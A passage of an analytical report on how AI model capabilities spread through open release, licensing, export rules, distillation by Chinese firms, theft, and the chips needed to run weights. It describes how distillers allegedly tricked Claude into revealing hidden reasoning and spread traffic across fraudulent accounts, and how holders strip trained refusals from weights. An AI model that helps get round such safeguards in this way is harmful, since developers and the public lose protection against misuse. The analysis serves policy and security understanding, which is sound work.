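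Both sides have commercial reasons for their positions. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The merits of open release depend largely on whether defenders can use a model's help faster than attackers can. For software flaws they sometimes can, because a maintainer who finds a flaw can fix it for every user who installs the update, though hospitals and small firms often install updates late or never. The argument that open release helps defenders is weaker for biological weapons, where a model might help someone plan an attack long before anyone has developed and distributed a treatment.

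Closed developers can also give defenders access without publishing the weights, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This answers part of the letter's argument, but the company still decides who counts as a defender. The Hugging Face investigators were clearly defenders, and they still needed an open model.

### Licensed transfer

A licensed transfer might go to a cloud company that sells the model to its own customers, a bank that must keep its data in-house, or a government that wants the model in a national data centre. The contract can limit where the recipient keeps the weights, who can access them, and what the model is used for. It can also require security checks and the deletion of all copies when the contract ends.

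The developer's engineers can openly help a licensed buyer install the model, explain its architecture and supply newer versions, none of which a thief gets. In the nuclear cases, help from experienced people often determined whether an effort succeeded. But the buyer depends on the developer, which can stop the updates or, if it keeps the encryption key, refuse to unlock the weights.

Otherwise the contract works mainly through the threat of lawsuits and lost business. That threat should deter a bank with a reputation to protect. It would be much less likely to deter a government that had decided to keep a copy, since the data centre is on its territory and its own courts would hear the case. The file's security also depends on the recipient, as Mistral found when a customer's employee leaked Miqu.

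An estimate of breakout time depends on whether the weights themselves move. China's draft makes this distinction fairly clearly. A Chinese company would need no licence to let foreigners use a restricted model through a website or app while the weights stay in China. Installing the model in a customer's data centre abroad would count as an export. If the company owns the overseas data centre, it could get an automatic licence, presumably because it keeps control of the weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide, lists the licensing of model weights among the transactions that companies already have to register.

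In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration created a general US export control on model weights, under a new category called ECCN 4E091. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, with exceptions for firms based in close allies. The rule did not cover published weights or any closed model weaker than the best open one, since there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is free to download. Every improvement in open models would therefore have narrowed the rule. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

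In June 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, proposed training all frontier models in the United States to keep their weights under American jurisdiction (House Select Committee on China's *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025)). Developers could still send copies of the weights to data centres abroad. His plan addresses this only indirectly, through security standards for those data centres and a limit on how much American computing power may be overseas.

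The US government has since used narrower orders. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen, reported on 22 June 2026 that the Commerce Department had barred foreign entities from using two AI models. Two weeks later 深圳市商务发展促进中心 reported that the department had revoked an export-control order on Anthropic's core models, which was probably the same order. It isn't clear that any standing American rule on weights has replaced 4E091. The June order shows that the government can restrict particular models at short notice, so a foreign customer that relies on access to an American model could lose it within days. A customer that already holds the weights could keep running them, legally or not.

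## Training a copy on another model's answers

Any customer of a closed model can distill it without its weights by saving its answers and training another model on them. Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model this way is not exporting it. Rules on exporting weights therefore don't cover distillation.

### How distillation works

The stronger model is the teacher and the new one is the student. A simple version has four steps.

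1. The copier writes a large set of prompts, usually aimed at one kind of task, such as repairing faulty code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It discards the bad answers. For code and mathematics, a program can often do the checking.
4. It fine-tunes the student on the rest, so that the student learns to predict the teacher's answers.

Developers routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the answers of their own larger ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Training on answers from a competitor's model is disputed, and OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

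A teacher model can also grade answers, which provides the scores needed to train a student model with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude models grade answers against a checklist.

The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because it shows the student how to reach a solution. Developers usually hide this text or show only a summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several ways around this. Alibaba allegedly added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer. Claude returns a coded reference to its hidden reasoning so that a later request can continue from it. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with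 a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

Distillation shortens training but doesn't eliminate it, because the copier still needs a base model, chips and its own training run.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, the figures Mahmood cited to Congress. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and details attached to the requests, and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within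 24 hours.

The US government took up the complaint on 23 April in a memo by Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. He described campaigns with "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*) but did not name any company (Defense One, 2026).

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Euronext reports. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, roughly what a busy programmer might send, so no single account had to look unusual.

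On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies as saying that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them.

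Anthropic has given the most detailed counts. The figure for Z.ai comes from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's September report.

| Company | Period | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million |
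| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | June to July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their counts don't add up to a total.

Some of this traffic came from the Chinese companies' own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way over ten days.

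None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation.

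Nobody outside the accusing companies and agencies can check most of these claims, because no one has published the server logs or account records. Anthropic can see its own traffic better than anyone else, but it competes with the companies it accuses. The American accounts also differ in some details. The advisory lists Anthropic's Fable 5 among the models that Moonshot distilled, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, but in Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's requests went mostly to Opus models. The report's only distillation case involving Fable seems to be an attempt by Z.ai, which gave up and switched to an Opus model. Large-scale collection still likely took place, since OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their own models.

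The US government has so far mostly threatened penalties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions would be "on the table" where distillation amounts to theft. In April, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The three agencies also suggested that developers secretly give slightly altered answers to suspected distillers. That could spoil a student model's training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would unknowingly get worse answers.

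### How much text the exchanges contain

The number of exchanges says little until one knows how long they are. If each contained 2,000 tokens of usable text, or about 1,500 words, the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's letter would come to

$$28.8 \times 10^{6} \times 2{,}000 = 5.76 \times 10^{10} \text{ tokens}$$

or about 58 billion. DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion tokens to pre-train V3, the base model for R1. (Pre-training is the main run, on general text.) The exchanges would therefore equal about 0.4% of such a training set. At 500 tokens each the share is 0.1%, and at 20,000 it is nearly 4%.

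The longer figure is possible, because a model working on a large program may read and write a lot of text. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. But traffic overstates the amount of training material, because each request in a long session usually resends the whole conversation, so the same text is counted many times.

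Training on 58 billion tokens takes little computation by the standards of a large developer. A training run needs roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses. For a student that uses 95 billion weights at a time, as Alibaba's largest Qwen model does, that makes

$$6 \times 95 \times 10^{9} \times 5.76 \times 10^{10} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 1,000 chips could do this in about 23 hours. The same chips would need 19 months for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch's estimate for the largest Chinese training runs. The 23-hour figure excludes repeated passes over the data, failed attempts and any reinforcement learning afterwards, all of which can multiply the total.

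Nearly all the computation goes into training the base model, so how much time distillation saves depends on where that model comes from. A company that trains its own still has to do the main training run. An actor that downloads an open-weight model needs only to fine-tune it.

Anthropic, which supports American limits on chip exports, argues that distillation strengthens the case for those limits because large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. Collecting the answers requires hardly any, since the teacher's developer supplies the chips that produce them, and fine-tuning on them takes a moderate number. The argument is stronger for training a competitive base model beforehand and improving the student through reinforcement learning afterward.

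### Why a small set of answers can matter

A base model has learned a lot of mathematics and programming from its training data, but it often fails to apply that knowledge over many steps. The internet contains relatively few texts that work through a hard problem in full, including the failed attempts, but a teacher model can generate millions of them.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected a Google Gemini model's reasoning and answers to only 1,000 questions, then fine-tuned an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights on them (*s1*, 2025). The Qwen model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%. On graduate-level science questions, where factual knowledge matters more, its score rose by only about eight percentage points. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored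 facility.

Good answers also save computation in reinforcement learning, where a student learns little from a task it never solves. A student that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has to generate about 1,000 attempts for each success that can be rewarded. If training on some worked examples raises its success rate to one in ten, it needs only about ten.

DeepSeek compared the two methods in its January 2025 report on R1. It trained one 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone and another of the same kind on R1's answers. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 47% on the mathematics competition, and the one trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the cheaper way to improve a small model, but that going beyond the current limits may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

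These experiments mostly tested mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Anthropic says its research also found large gains in coding, reasoning and work with software tools, from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also found that distilling a frontier model can help a student reach dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. If so, a developer can't prevent the transfer just by training its model to refuse dangerous questions. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, so the student's developer has to add new ones.

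### The dispute over how much distillation explains

An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The three agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, makes the weaker claim in Just Security that distillation is part of the reason for China's rapid progress.

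Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, dismissed Anthropic's accusations as an attempt to hold China back. But a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a Qwen model, warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

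The agencies also criticized the reported $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek's training because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only V3's final training and excluded earlier research. Including the price of the answers probably wouldn't change it much. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would cost about $6,000, assuming 2,000 tokens each and $20 per million tokens, though DeepSeek may have taken far more from other companies' models. The price of the answers is also a poor measure of their value to the copier, since it doesn't show how much research and training they replace.

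Z.ai says GLM-5.3 differs from GLM-5.2 only in its later training. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic claims that Z.ai distilled hacking skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. If that is right, some of the model's large gain in hacking came from those models' answers, but how much is unknown. Measuring it would require repeating the later training without those answers and comparing the results, and only Z.ai has everything needed to do that.

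The lag of several months between closed and open models could result from distillation or from independent work. A distiller will always trail because it has to wait for the teacher's release, collect answers and train, but a company that independently works out how a new model was made would trail too.

Cutting off the supply of answers would be a better test. In October, Anthropic said that new defences had reduced the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expected distillers to adapt and had not yet faced a very sophisticated, persistent attempt. According to IBTimes UK, The Information then reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. None of the three companies had confirmed this. If the report is true, one developer's defences mainly send distillers to another, and the effect on Chinese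 models would show only if all the leading developers blocked access at about the same time. Even then, distillers would keep the answers they had already collected.

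## What it takes to run and maintain weights someone else trained

An actor that steals, downloads, licenses or distills a model then has to run the weights on hardware it owns or rents. How much hardware it needs depends first on how much memory the model requires, and then on how much work the actor wants from it.

### Memory for one copy

Chips generate text quickly only if the weights are in their fast memory. The memory needed is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up, plus working space for every conversation. At one byte per weight, a model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so sixteen of them hold 1.28 terabytes, which leaves 280 gigabytes for conversations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility, so an actor could comply and still run such a model.

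Some developers now store most of a model's weights in about half a byte each. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but its file is only about 1.56 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero*, an account by Umans AI, a small company that sells access to open models. That is still slightly too big for a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which have 1.536 terabytes of memory between them, so Umans AI needed two of those servers or one with eight newer B300s. DeepSeek's V4-Pro file is about 960 gigabytes, according to vLLM's installation guide, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, so it would fit on sixteen H100s with 320 gigabytes to spare.

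The working space holds intermediate results for the earlier parts of a conversation, so that the chips don't have to recompute them for every new word. In long conversations it can take up a lot of memory. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes tests on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A single server of eight H20s running V4-Pro had enough memory left over for only one conversation of a million tokens.

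Most of the largest open models use a design called mixture of experts, which saves computation but not memory. In nearly every layer, Kimi K3 has 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only 16 of them, plus two that every token uses. Each token therefore uses 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3*, a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight used, so Kimi K3 needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, about 1/27 of what it would need if it used all its weights. All the experts still have to stay in memory, because the next token may go to different ones.

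An actor that doesn't mind waiting might be able to run one copy of a very large model without AI chips by keeping the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is slower but much cheaper. With Kimi K3, for example, the machine would have to read about 60 gigabytes of weights for each token. A large server that reads 500 gigabytes a second could produce at most about eight tokens a second, or roughly six words.

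### From one conversation to thousands

When a model serves a single conversation, the chips spend most of their time reading weights from memory rather than doing arithmetic, so the H20 does surprisingly well despite its low computing power. LMSYS calculates that a B300 has about 46 times the peak computing power of an H20 in this use but only 1.67 times the memory speed. The fastest B300 result it cites for one conversation was 384 tokens per second, compared with 271 on H20s. Converting H20s into H100-equivalents, which is done by computing power, would therefore badly understate their inference performance.

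Chips can also read a weight once and use it for many conversations at once, so a busy server produces much more text in total, though each user gets it more slowly. On sixteen B200s, Umans AI got 79.5 tokens per second from Kimi K3 for one conversation and a combined maximum of about 430 for many at once. Lambda, a cloud company, measured 298 tokens per second across 32 conversations on the same number of chips.

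For holders who want many agents or users at once, the number they can serve is roughly

$$\text{agents} = \frac{\text{servers} \times \text{tokens per second per server}}{\text{tokens per second per agent}}$$

With V4-Pro, LMSYS got 4,670 tokens per second from each server of eight H20 chips, and each conversation received about 36.5 tokens per second. That is about 128 conversations per server, or 16 per chip. Serving them takes more chips than this figure implies, because separate servers read the users' prompts. Memory also limits the number of long conversations. In the same setup, a server had room for at most 64 conversations of 256,000 tokens each, or 16 of a million.

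Agents that write software are much more demanding, because they read far more than they write. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes a test built from 393 recorded coding sessions, in which the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier parts of the session, so the chips can reuse saved results, but they still have to store them all. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* reports that Kimi K3 handled 3,976 tokens per second on each B200 in this test. Nearly all of those tokens are input, which makes the figure look much higher than the other measurements. If the average request is close to the median, each chip completes one request about every 36 seconds and writes only about 12 tokens per second.

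The table applies both measurements to uses of different sizes. The numbers of agents and users are illustrative, and the last column is based on an assumed rate of one request a minute from each.

| Use | Agents or users at once | H20s for short conversations with V4-Pro | B200s for long coding sessions with Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a small group | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Large hacking operation | 1,000 | 64 | 600 |
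| Automated research | 100,000 | 6,250 | 60,000 |
| Service for a whole economy | 10 million | 625,000 | 6 million |

The two columns differ about tenfold for the larger uses, partly because the H20 column leaves out prompt processing. An estimate of how many agents an actor could run therefore means little unless we know what the agents do.

A small group that wants advice can spend relatively little. A single conversation at 36.5 tokens per second produces over two million words a day, more than the group could read. The group can also rent chips instead of buying them. Sixteen B200s cost $28 to $42 an hour at the rental prices SemiAnalysis lists. Renting is riskier with a stolen model than with an open one, because the cloud company might notice what its customer is running.

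Some larger jobs can also run on few chips if they aren't urgent. A server that handles 128 agents at once could do in about eight days what 1,000 agents do in one. That delay may be fine for searching a widely used program for flaws, but not for an attacker who wants to hit thousands of networks before their owners can react, or a government that wants to offer a model to its whole population every day.

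### Ord's argument about computation at inference

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that having the weights could come to matter less. Reasoning models get better results by working on a problem for longer, which takes more computation per answer. Ord's rule of thumb is that increasing inference computation tenfold improves results about as much as increasing training computation fivefold.

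He considers a case in which training stays at the level of GPT-4 while computation at inference grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would cost much more than the avoided training at the scale at which companies use leading models. The same chips could also run only a hundredth as many copies. Open models would become less important too, because their users would have to supply most of the computation themselves.

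GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the same case in similar words, but more cautiously. It predicts that the change will reduce the value of securing weights only "somewhat". That seems closer to the truth, partly because the effect depends so much on what the holder wants to do.

Suppose a hard question needs 200,000 tokens of reasoning and an easy one needs 2,000. At 36.5 tokens per second, the hard question takes about an hour and a half to answer and the easy one takes 55 seconds. A group planning one attack can wait that long. An actor that needs thousands of hard answers at once would need a hundred times as many chips as it would for easy ones, so Ord's argument is strong for large operations but weak for small ones.

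Training has kept growing, although his scenario also assumed it would stop. The cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, so a thief who copies a new model saves far more than it cost to train GPT-4.

Developers also use a lot of inference during training, which Ord treats as a separate case. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. To choose a move, it called its neural network thousands of times to search through possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the result of that search directly, and repeated the process with the improved network. Developers could do something similar with language models by having a model reason at length and training its successor on the best results. The weights would then contain the benefit of that computation, and a thief would get it without paying for the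 computation.

Running a given model also gets cheaper over time. In April 2026, V4-Pro ran at about 2,200 tokens per second on each of Nvidia's GB300 chips. By June, programmers had raised this to about 11,200 at the same speed per user, according to PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang*. Newer chips also help, with the GB300 reaching about twice the throughput of the older B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*.

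A fivefold gain from software and a twofold gain from chips would together offset a tenfold increase in reasoning, but not a hundredfold one. The software gain came in the first two months after V4-Pro's release, when much of the code was still immature, so it doesn't establish a yearly rate.

Algorithmic progress reduces the cost of running a model further, because better training methods let smaller models do what only large ones could before. This cost may not fall as fast as the computation needed for training. But if it also fell threefold a year, the same money would buy a hundred times as much reasoning after a little over four years.

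Falling costs weaken Ord's argument more for open models than for stolen ones. Better software and chips can make an old stolen model cheaper to run, but better training methods help only those who get a newer model. An actor with few chips may eventually do better with a small open model than with a large stolen one that is equally capable.

### What the holder can change

Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune them for their own purposes, such as working in a particular language or writing a particular kind of code. They can also remove the model's trained refusals, as they could with an open model. Any separate programs that screen questions and answers stay on the developer's servers, so they no longer apply. Banerjee's informal blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development among the uses an attacker might have for a model without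 safeguards.

Full fine-tuning needs much more memory than inference because the computer has to store several extra numbers for every weight. Each weight typically takes about 16 bytes in total, so a trillion-weight model needs around 16 terabytes, the memory of about 200 H100s. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. These methods need only a little more memory than inference, and they are often enough to change the model's style or behaviour.

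*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), warns that such methods could let small teams, or even individuals, increase the abilities of public models without the resources for a full training run. The holder's throughput still limits how many attempts the model can make in reinforcement learning, so some improvements require a lot of computing power.

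### What the file lacks

To run the weights, the holder needs serving software, which spreads them over the chips, schedules requests and manages working memory. For a popular open model, other people write this software. Umans AI had no advance notice of Kimi K3 but offered it to customers on the day Moonshot published the weights, because two open-source programs supported the model that day.

Getting the software to run well takes longer. On one pair of B200 servers, Umans AI first used a configuration that could safely handle only two agents at a time. Another configuration on the same chips had room for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each, although they would have been very slow if all had been active at once. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that V4-Pro's throughput per chip on hardware from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, rose 110-fold in 26 days, from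 a first version that barely worked.

A thief who copies a closed model can't count on this kind of help. The model's design may differ from anything the open-source programs support, so the thief's engineers may have to work out how the layers fit together and write the missing code. They also can't ask for help in public. A state could probably manage this work, but a small criminal group might get only a poor version running, or fail entirely. Stealing the developer's serving code as well would solve much of the problem.

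To use a model as an agent, the holder also needs tools that let the model run programs, search documents and keep notes between steps. Open-source tools exist, but developers often train a model to work with particular tools, and it may do worse with others. Without the training data, the holder can't easily find out why the model fails at something.

The most valuable thing the weights don't provide is knowledge of how to build the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this algorithmic insights and divide it into methods for the main training run, later training, and running the finished model. It includes ways to choose data and to predict a large model's performance from small trials. Some of this knowledge is recorded in code and documents, and some is known only to the researchers.

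A thief can use stolen weights at once, without further research. A stolen training method doesn't provide a model that can answer questions or attack a network, but it can improve every model the thief trains from then on. For example, someone who stole the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers before its inventors published it could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterward.

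Using stolen training methods takes chips, data and skilled researchers, so their value depends more on who has them than is the case with stolen weights. North Korea, which lacks the chips to use such methods, could do more with a finished model, while a large Chinese developer might prefer the methods.

Insights are also harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways insights could leak. The experts thought even weak attackers could often get insights from people, for instance when an employee says too much in casual conversation.

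Banerjee thinks weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer made it. He makes an exception for models trained on internal company documents, since a thief might learn the developer's secrets by asking the model. A commenter on the post doubted this, because current models don't reveal how they were trained. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's secrets too, which would make the disagreement matter less.

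### How a copy ages

A stolen model keeps its abilities, but its advantage over freely available models shrinks. If the best open models catch up after about four months, a thief who copies a model on the day of its public release gains at most four months over waiting. More generally, the gain in months is

$$G = L + e - d$$

where L is the lag of open models behind public releases, e is how long before its release the thief copied the model, and d is how long the thief needs to get it running. With a lag of four months and one month of setting up, copying a model on its release date gains three months. Copying it three months earlier gains six. The gain could be larger if the developer never releases the model, because competitors then can't distill it and may not know what it can do.

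For some purposes, a few months with the best model are enough, and a thief who wants to break into a particular network may need it for only a week. But a model's hacking ability also loses value in absolute terms, because defenders keep fixing the flaws it can find. Its help with a biological weapon probably loses value more slowly, because defences against such a weapon take longer to put in place.

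The copy's knowledge also stops at the date of its training data. The holder can give it newer documents, which works well for facts but less well for skills. To improve its skills, the holder has to train the model further or get a newer one. A holder that fine-tuned the old model has to repeat that work on the new one.

A thief who wants to stay at the frontier would therefore have to steal again every few months. Banerjee notes that a developer would probably tighten its security after a theft, so the thief might get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many. If there is only one chance, the thief has a reason to wait for a model worth more than a few months' lead.

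The short lead also limits what a thief can earn. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, but he doubts that the weights would be worth so much when open models are only a few months behind. Selling access to the public looks even less promising. A state with few chips couldn't match the developer's prices, and the developer could test whether the service was using the stolen model. For example, the developer could train the model in advance to respond unusually to a secret phrase.

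### A copy that can do AI research

The calculation changes if the stolen model can speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines a developer whose internal-only model makes its research five times as fast. In the four months that an open equivalent might take to appear, the developer would do 20 months' worth of research at the old pace. A rival without the model would do four months' worth and fall another 16 months' worth behind. If the rival stole the model at the start and could use it equally well, it would also do 20 months' worth.

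Such a copy could also help replace what the file lacks by writing its own serving software, building tools, and trying to rediscover the developer's training methods. Having a finished model would then be closer to being able to build one than it is today, and the successor the copy helped to produce would matter more than the copy's own abilities.

However, the fivefold speed-up depends on having enough chips. Research agents need to run many conversations at once, and testing most of their ideas requires training other models. If the model reasons at length before each answer, as Ord expects, the same chips can run fewer agents. A large Chinese developer with a stolen copy might come close to the original developer's pace. North Korea, with the same copy, might lack the chips to test more than a few of the model's ideas.

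## How well chip stocks measure AI latency

The routes to a model fit into one measure. An actor that wants a capability can train a model that has it or obtain one from somebody else, and will normally take the quicker way. It then has to run the model on as many chips as the intended use requires. The time to the capability is therefore

$$T = \min(T_{\text{train}},\ T_{\text{obtain}}) + T_{\text{deploy}}$$

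Training time runs from assembling a cluster to the end of post-training. For an actor that distills a model, it covers the smaller training run that distillation still requires. The time to obtain ends when the actor gets the weights through a theft, a leak, an open release or a licence. Deployment time includes any wait for more chips.

Having more chips shortens training and deployment, but it hardly affects how long it takes to obtain existing weights. That depends mostly on how well other developers guard their weights, which ones they publish and whom they license them to.

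A chip count therefore measures latency well if nobody has yet trained a model with the capability, or if everyone who has one can keep its weights from others. The time to obtain weights is then so long that it drops out of the formula, and the other two times both depend on chips. Nuclear breakout estimates rest on a similar assumption, since they leave out material from abroad.

Chips can still indirectly affect how long it takes to obtain weights. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that Chinese developers had too few chips to serve their customers well. It described this as one reason they published their weights, because hosting companies with better hardware could then run the models for them. If so, China's chip shortage helped others obtain a good open model sooner.

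### Four invented states

The model from the earlier example needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Suppose that one copy runs on sixteen H100s and that four states want the model's capabilities.

- The *builder* has 100,000 chips and no weights.
- The *downloader* has 2,000 chips and the best open model.
- The *small thief* has 2,000 chips and a stolen copy of the frontier model.
- The *large thief* has 100,000 chips and the same stolen copy.

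| State | Main run on its own chips | First working copy | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 145 days | 145 days | 6,250 |
| Downloader | About 20 years | A few days, but of a weaker model | 125 |
| Small thief | About 20 years | About a month | 125 |
| Large thief | 145 days | About a month | 6,250 |

The one-month figure for the thieves is an assumption about how long their engineers need to write software for a closed model. The builder's figure of 145 days is a best case because it covers only the main training run. If the builder also has to run its own experiments, it may need 1.8 to 4.1 years. The two states with 2,000 chips would do better to wait for methods that need less compute than to start a 20-year training run, but they would still need about 3.7 years even if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year.

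The two thieves get a frontier model at the same time, almost four months before the builder. The downloader gets one as good when open models catch up, which takes four to eight months at the lags testers measured in 2026. An analyst who counted only chips would instead rank the builder and the large thief equal first, with the other two far behind, and would place the small thief 20 years behind the builder.

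The builder could also download the open model on the first day, and an open model as good as its own might be available by the time its training run finished. With these numbers, its 100,000 chips save it little or no time. It would still have reasons to train, such as wanting a better model than anyone publishes or doubting that others will keep publishing.

The chip count is a better guide to how much work each state can do. By day 145, the small thief has run 125 copies for 115 days. The builder then starts 6,250 copies and overtakes the small thief's total in a little over two days. If experiments delay the builder to 1.8 years, it still catches up 13 days after starting. A large chip stock quickly makes up for a late start, provided the use depends on total work and the small thief hasn't already achieved its aim.

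Deployment takes longest for large-scale uses. An operation that needs 1,000 copies at once needs 16,000 chips. The large thief already has that many, but the small thief has only 2,000 and must either buy, rent or smuggle another 14,000 or take eight times as long to do the work.

### The argument that chips remain the main measure

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. A company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could try to make up the difference by inventing better methods, but testing ideas takes chips too, so the leaders have an advantage there as well. It could copy the leaders' methods, but they can also copy its methods, especially if it publishes its models. Distillation is the only approach that clearly favours the follower. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks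 a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it, but admits that the evidence is limited. One example is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of that process, so the sixfold saving is an upper bound on its contribution.

Nobody can steal a model before someone has trained it, so the actors with the most chips largely determine when a capability first exists. They can also run more copies of their best model to do their own research. Epoch AI thinks this could soon widen the capability gap even if the chip gap stays the same.

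Lennart Heim argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that export controls affect an entire AI ecosystem more than they affect individual training runs. A country with few chips can gather enough for one impressive model and still have too few for experiments, customers and the next model. China's experience in 2025 fits this argument. Days after launching Kimi K2, Moonshot acknowledged users' complaints that the model was extremely slow, and Mint reports that DeepSeek delayed a launch to avoid similar problems.

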